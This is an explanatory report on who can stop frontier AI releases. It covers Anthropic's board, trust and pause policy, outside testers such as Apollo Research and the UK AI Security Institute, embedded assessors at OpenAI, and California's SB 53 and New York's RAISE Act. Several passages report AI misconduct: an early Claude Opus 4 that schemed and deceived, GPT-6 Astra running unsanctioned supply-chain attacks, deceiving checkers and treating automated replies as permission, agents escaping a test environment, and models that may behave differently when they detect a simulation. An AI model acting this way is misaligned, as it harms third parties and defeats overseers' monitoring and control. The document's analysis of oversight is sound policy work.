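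The board could stop a release by majority vote. The trust's directors could do so by themselves only if enough of their seats were filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted against stopping it, the chief executive would have broken the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest.

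### The commitment to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the protections each level required. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

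By 2025 Anthropic could use stopgap measures instead of pausing. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic itself would judge whether the stopgap measures were good enough.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause if safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, no longer commits it to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind. After readers asked about this, Anthropic added a clarification in April. Its list of changes says that even where the policy does not require a pause, "we remain free to take measures such as pausing", which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic said the amendment did not significantly change the substance, which is true, because a company is always free to pause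 its own work.

Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than the company expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Ambiguous thresholds make an automatic pause hard to apply. Anthropic had struggled with one two weeks earlier, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Under the old policy, a model that could automate enough AI research needed a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misalignment. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

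The rewrite also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Amodei (2026) defends the general idea behind this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is a serious argument against one company giving up on AI, but a weaker one against the 2023 promise, which only required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards for its next models were ready.

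Critics think Anthropic has kept too much freedom for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, some because they thought it had pushed other companies in the same direction.

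Mowshowitz's prediction was too pessimistic in at least one respect, since Anthropic announced a delay of its own a month later. By 1 September, it had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Loosening the duty to pause has not stopped Anthropic from pausing, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it must pause.

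### The restricted release of Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and made the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 available only to trusted partners, instead of delaying the whole release.

In October 2024, well before it had such a model, Anthropic described a similar plan, which it called non-binding. It would vet partners who needed looser safeguards, based on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Vetting suits hacking skills well, because a company that defends hospital networks may need the same help that an attacker wants.

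Under the policy, management had the authority to split the model, and the evidence came largely from the company's own tests. Anthropic does not appear to have named any reviewer who asked for the restriction. Management could also have reversed it by admitting more partners or loosening the public model's safeguards. The board could have overruled management in either direction, but the trust could have acted only through the directors it elects. Only the US Department of Commerce overrode Anthropic that month, through its export control directive.

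A restricted release is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay, because the company still has a product to sell, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to withhold some abilities from most of its customers.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had then. It wanted the extra time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

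Amodei also disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These classifiers are smaller AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers for signs of dangerous use. The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve, although some press reports, including Johnson's, treated it as part of the six-week delay. Anthropic had separately limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

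Amodei presents all these as the company's own decisions. He writes that "we" decided, without crediting the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, the trust or an outside tester. Somebody must have reported that the classifiers were inadequate, but the public does not know who, or whether anyone asked for a longer delay. The same management could end the release pause when it considers the classifiers good enough. It could also start training early or postpone it again, and Amodei said he would postpone it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The board could overrule him, but no published rule requires its consent.

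Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Presumably the effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods once training starts.

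Both assessments can be right, because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers and part of its lead even if it barely changes when the world reaches dangerous AI. The forecast also leaves out much of the delay's purpose. Better security will be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the model's weights, even if it does not slow AI progress at all.

Lifland expects more from another of the company's experiments. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The forecasters estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The comparison is between a repeated practice and a single delay, and Anthropic has only promised to try the 14-day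 wait.

Outsiders also cannot easily check that the training delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would risk the company's reputation for little gain and that an employee would probably expose it. They also pointed to staff transfers as a sacrifice that is harder to fake. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and according to Nolan it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

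### The trust and the founders' vote

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Buyers got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes two special shares that together decide who sits on the board:

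| Holder | What the share controls | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in it for 90 days |

The expiry terms come from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two powers apply to different votes, so the founders cannot use their 50.1% to outvote the trust when it chooses its directors. On a board of seven, the trust would choose four directors and the founders would normally decide the other three.

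If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid the release, but they could ask their four directors to order Amodei to wait. Those directors could dismiss him if he refused, and the trustees could replace directors who would not act. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the people it affects. This would give them a good defence if shareholders sued. But these steps take time and a launch can be days away, so the trustees would have to learn of the problem early enough to complete them.

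They may also need help judging it. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The other three trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems fair, which makes the trust's right to request outside reviews more important.

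Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic has created a separate class of shares for employees that carries votes only on certain matters. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, but suspected that the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published, contained a way to dissolve the trust.

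The people closest to management also have a large role on the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs it. According to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she also sits on the nominations committee, which stock exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

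The founders' voting power can help safety as well as weaken oversight, because ordinary shareholders cannot vote out the directors for a costly delay or for breaking a safety promise.

### A promise the company can rewrite

The State Council set a six-year pause in filling the Three Gorges reservoir and later cut it to 23 months. Anthropic can likewise loosen its own Responsible Scaling Policy if its board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The main constraint on the company is the trouble it would face for breaking or weakening its promises.

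Anthropic publishes every version of its release policy, often with the changes marked, and has admitted breaches. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. That is reasonable, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had just missed.

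A change Anthropic made in May 2025 deserves more suspicion. Its security standard for more dangerous models had required protection against insiders, except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On 14 May the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. The outside tester Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Readers could see exactly what had changed in the standard but could not delay the amendment or the launch.

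Employees have more influence because the company needs them and they see what it does not publish. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of the policy and let staff ask informally about possible violations. But the channels cover only the current policy, so once the company deletes a rule, employees can no longer report violations of it. Jacob Coxon resigned over AI safety and later spoke at a protest outside the San Francisco headquarters, which drew attention to the issue but did not give him a say in the next release.

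Amodei emphasizes reputation. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices led them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice as a result, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Recruiting this way gives Anthropic a reason to keep its promises, because employees who joined for a practice may leave if the company drops it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that some candidates may praise a practice only because they want the job. He also argues that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

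Investors did not punish the company for the November delay. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could have had other causes, and a six-week delay is a small test. If a company had spent billions of dollars on a finished model and a rival was about to release a better one, it would find it much harder to wait to protect its reputation.

Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary promises either. In his November essay, he proposes that the government be able to block the release, internal training or internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects any such system to involve disputed judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to judge the dangers of their own products.

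## Outside testers of AI models

The reviewers inside OpenAI and Anthropic all depend in some way on the company whose models they review. Outside testers are further from management and have sometimes given blunt advice, but none appears to have the power to stop a release.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to look for blind spots in its own safety assessment. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue another goal. Apollo tested how well an early version of Claude Opus 4 could carry out sabotage and how readily it would try. Many tests gave the model a goal that it could reach more easily by deceiving people.

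Apollo's advice is the closest AI parallel to the Chinese panel's advice to delay. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version, internally or externally, because it found that the model "schemes and deceives" at high rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) included this advice, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release.

Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions. They blamed it partly on a known fault: the model was too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a customer writes to set the model up. Anthropic reduced this fault in later versions and expected the final model to deceive people about as rarely as other recent models. As a precaution, it released the final version with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These mainly guard against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model's weights, so they did little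 about the problem Apollo had found.

Apollo did not test the final version. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, get such feedback and then not bring Apollo back.

Anthropic did not release the version of the model that Apollo had told it to hold back. It released a newer version, but only its own staff judged whether that version had solved the problem. The FDA similarly sometimes approves a drug on new evidence without consulting its advisory panel again.

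*Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a good reason for a retest. When a model has one large and obvious fault, people may blame that fault for behaviour that has another cause, so a second assessment after the fault was fixed might have been almost as useful as the first. The post still calls the release very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and says there was some value in letting anyone test the model sooner.

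A retest would have been feasible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. A tester with both can run the same test on each and see whether the rate of deception has fallen.

But access to the final version helps little if it comes just before the launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, complained that it had relatively little time to test o3, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the model would have performed better if testers had put in more effort. Rushed testing usually makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, because testers who run out of time are more likely to miss abilities the model has than to report ones it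 lacks.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing safety reports. But Anthropic published the advice together with the finished model, so nobody outside the company could use it to argue for delaying the release.

### The British and American institutes

The UK and US governments also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. In late 2024, under earlier names, they published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

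Both institutes depend on the developers' cooperation. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes the institute's security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" and lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

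The institutes can get more access than a paying customer. The American agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The British institute has also tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally.

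Judging from public descriptions, these agreements do not seem to guarantee a minimum time for testing. The developer chooses when to hand over a model and when to launch it, so in practice it decides how long the testers have. The time available affects the results, since UK AISI has found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power.

Neither institute issues a licence or a pass mark, so their reviews are advisory. The British institute says its role is to evaluate models and identify possible risks before they reach the public. CAISI's parent department issued the export control directive that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, but the testing agreements don't give CAISI the power to suspend models.

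Once a developer has published a model's weights, the institutes can test the model without permission, but the developer can no longer recall it, whatever the institutes find. UK AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they hacked about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. In several recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, AI models had attacked real systems when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same. It used other AI models to simulate everything Astra encountered, so no attack could reach a real system. It also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, to see what Astra would attempt without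 them.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures from the institute's technical report. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

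Astra often deceived the simulated people who checked the software. It also often asked for permission first, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as permission, even after noting that no human had written it.

In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks, the institute told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. This cut completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). With so few runs, the true rate with the clearer instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

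These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement on release day that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks supported that statement. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings could be true. OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, in which Astra seriously misbehaved about once in 1,600 tasks, while the institute chose hacking exercises that tempted the model to exceed its scope. OpenAI's figure is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants Astra to fix a website, but a company that wants it to test network security should give more weight to the institute's results.

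OpenAI knew about the British results when it released Astra. It had included them in the model's system card, and Socket, a software security company, was already discussing them on 4 September. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release. The report gave measurements and comparisons, but the institute does not appear to have publicly recommended for or against the launch. OpenAI could reasonably reply that customers would use Astra with the classifiers on, but the institute had no power to make the company delay the release until someone had shown that the classifiers would stop these attacks.

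The main weakness of the tests is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently. The institute thinks this may explain some of the behaviour. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent in a sealed-off part of the institute's research platform worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. In 2026 the institute discovered that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and tightened the security of its tests. Simulating everything prevents such accidents but makes it easier for a model to infer that its actions will have no consequences.

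The institute also tested Astra's successor. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberate weakness. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models found a way in. The institute published these results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

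### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning the model.

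In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's first embedded assessments, announced on 16 November, are more limited.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
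| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a study of the monitors may follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

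(In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

The assessors can use some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Each assessor's access depends on what it is assessing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

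If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, or go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can halt a release but seems to have no staff of its own. An advisory report could therefore affect its decision even if the public never sees the evidence. But the committee has no duty to act on the report, and Transluce's first assessment covers OpenAI's testing methods, not whether a particular model is ready for release.

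Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about the models that outsiders cannot test for themselves, although early warnings about these models would be especially useful.

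Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

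*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, since hiding that finding protects only the company.

The rules on conflicts of interest include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. By contrast, the FDA, not the drug company, checks the members of drug panels.

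Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The work could still make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent review.

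### Promises and access

The main complaint in November was that OpenAI had given its assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo, its assessors had to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees who wanted to report a problem quietly.

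OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics about the facts and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the pilots, offers a standard for judging them. The paper, by Jacob Charnock, Sophie Williams and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. It recommends that these cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's four pilots deal mainly with alignment and monitoring. None focuses on security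 controls and permissions, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment only months earlier. The Apollo and Transluce pilots also have end dates, so they are not continuous.

### Whether a developer's chosen testers can be independent

The more basic criticism is that developers choose their testers and control what they see. This matters even if the testers are honest. Suppose ten competent groups offer to examine a model, each with its own methods, and only three would find a particular flaw. A developer that suspects the flaw can invite some of the other seven, whose reports will mislead readers even though everything in them is true.

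A tester also has to consider that embarrassing a developer may end its access to models it cannot study any other way. The developer can let an agreement expire without threatening anyone. Payment adds to the problem, but refusing it does not remove the problem, since access is worth at least as much to a research group as a fee.

The best argument for cooperation is that it gives outsiders access that no law now routinely provides to private testers. A group that insisted on its own terms would probably have to wait until the model was on sale, and would never see the training records. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes the programme and calls the four assessors good picks. He doubts that OpenAI was forced to do any of it, though the company presents the assessments as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement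 with the US government.

Testers have also published findings unfavourable to developers. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying a model, and later got a place inside OpenAI. The British institute reported that Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did, and OpenAI let it test the next version. These cases suggest that developers don't drop every tester who criticises them, but they don't show how many groups have softened a report or were never invited.

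In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build ever more powerful models without people, and that some in the field called for regulation. Amodei did not credit METR when he announced Anthropic's training delay later that month, so the assessment may have affected the public debate more than the company's schedule.

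Developers also have legitimate reasons to control access. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be worth billions of dollars, and every extra person with access adds some risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that testers need secrecy too. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the test no longer measures safety. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware that could let each side keep its secrets. Embedded assessments protect the developer's secrets better than the tester's, because Transluce will run some of its own tests on equipment OpenAI provides.

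Someone other than the developer could choose the testers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers is a small step towards this. A government could keep a list of qualified testers and assign them, which would remove most of their incentive to please a developer. But officials could then exclude critics they disliked, and a developer's staff might be much less helpful to testers who lacked its goodwill.

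Better selection would not give the testers a say in the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight. As a modest remedy, a developer could tell its testers the planned release date, let them test the final version, and, before the launch, publish a written answer to any advice to wait. Anthropic could have done this for Claude Opus 4 without giving Apollo a veto. It would have taken some time and perhaps led to a week of uncomfortable press coverage.

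## Laws and government agreements on AI releases

Governments could give safety reviewers the power to block a release, which outside testers lack. The American states that have legislated mostly require developers to publish safety rules and follow them, so the company still decides whether to release a model. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one. China requires companies to complete a government filing before they offer an AI service to the public.

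| Instrument | What the developer must do before release | Who can stop or withdraw a model under it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on the model by release day | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, and file a statement of ownership and contacts | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
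| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Test and document the model and reduce serious risks | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | Carry out a security assessment and complete a filing | The internet regulator | Can include suspension of the service |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing tied to a particular release | Nobody | None |
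| Paris Call, November 2026 | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" | Nobody | None |

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators had weakened SB 53 before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

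California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

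The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding on a release and how it uses outside testers. The law doesn't prescribe what the company decides about any of them. A framework could lawfully let the chief executive alone decide whether to release a model after reading the test results.

SB 53 also requires the company to publish, by release day, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The company does not have to publish what those evaluators advised. When Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, it disclosed more than the law would have required.

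SB 53 gives more protection to reviewers inside the company. If an employee responsible for assessing these risks has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General. A safety reviewer could therefore take a warning to the state after the chief executive rejected it. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

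Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The smallest company subject to the full rules earns that much in less than 18 hours. The law provides no way to block a release or withdraw a model. The Attorney General has a stronger tool for OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring agreement, which protects a board committee's power to halt releases.

### What OpenAI has bound itself to do

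A duty to follow a safety framework binds a developer only to what the framework requires. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and as a public summary of its safety rules under the EU's code of practice. Much of the document describes what OpenAI might do. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and the company "may solicit" the views of outside experts. Its justification for a release draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and external experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could release a model without consulting any outside expert and still comply.

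The framework sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers but does not specify which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The top cybersecurity tier closely resembles the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. The tiers for losing control of a model are still mostly exploratory, and OpenAI has not yet set any for harmful manipulation.

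Some of the promises are firm. Every covered model must go through a set of evaluations before deployment, so releasing one without any tests would break the framework and therefore the law. OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it would be hard to prove in court that the company was wrong unless its own records contradicted its conclusion.

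Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because tests go out of date within months and a company that faces a penalty for breaking a specific promise will make fewer of them. SB 53 has this weakness, since a developer that writes a detailed framework takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague one.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could loosen a rule the day before a launch and tell the public four weeks later.

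### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

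OpenAI replied that it had to have those safeguards only if a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had the second. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty or a lawsuit over the complaint.

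The case never tested how a court would read the framework, but it shows that a lot can depend on one unclear sentence that the developer wrote and then interpreted. A similar complaint would probably be harder to bring now because, since May, OpenAI has kept the document it must legally obey separate from the Preparedness Framework, which it says goes beyond legal requirements in places. Breaking a promise that appears only in that framework may no longer violate SB 53, although misleading the public about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk still would.

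### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature initially went further than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Act would not have required officials to approve models in advance. But if the Attorney General sued, a court would have had to consider whether the release was too dangerous, as well as whether the company had published the right documents.

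Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed the original bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

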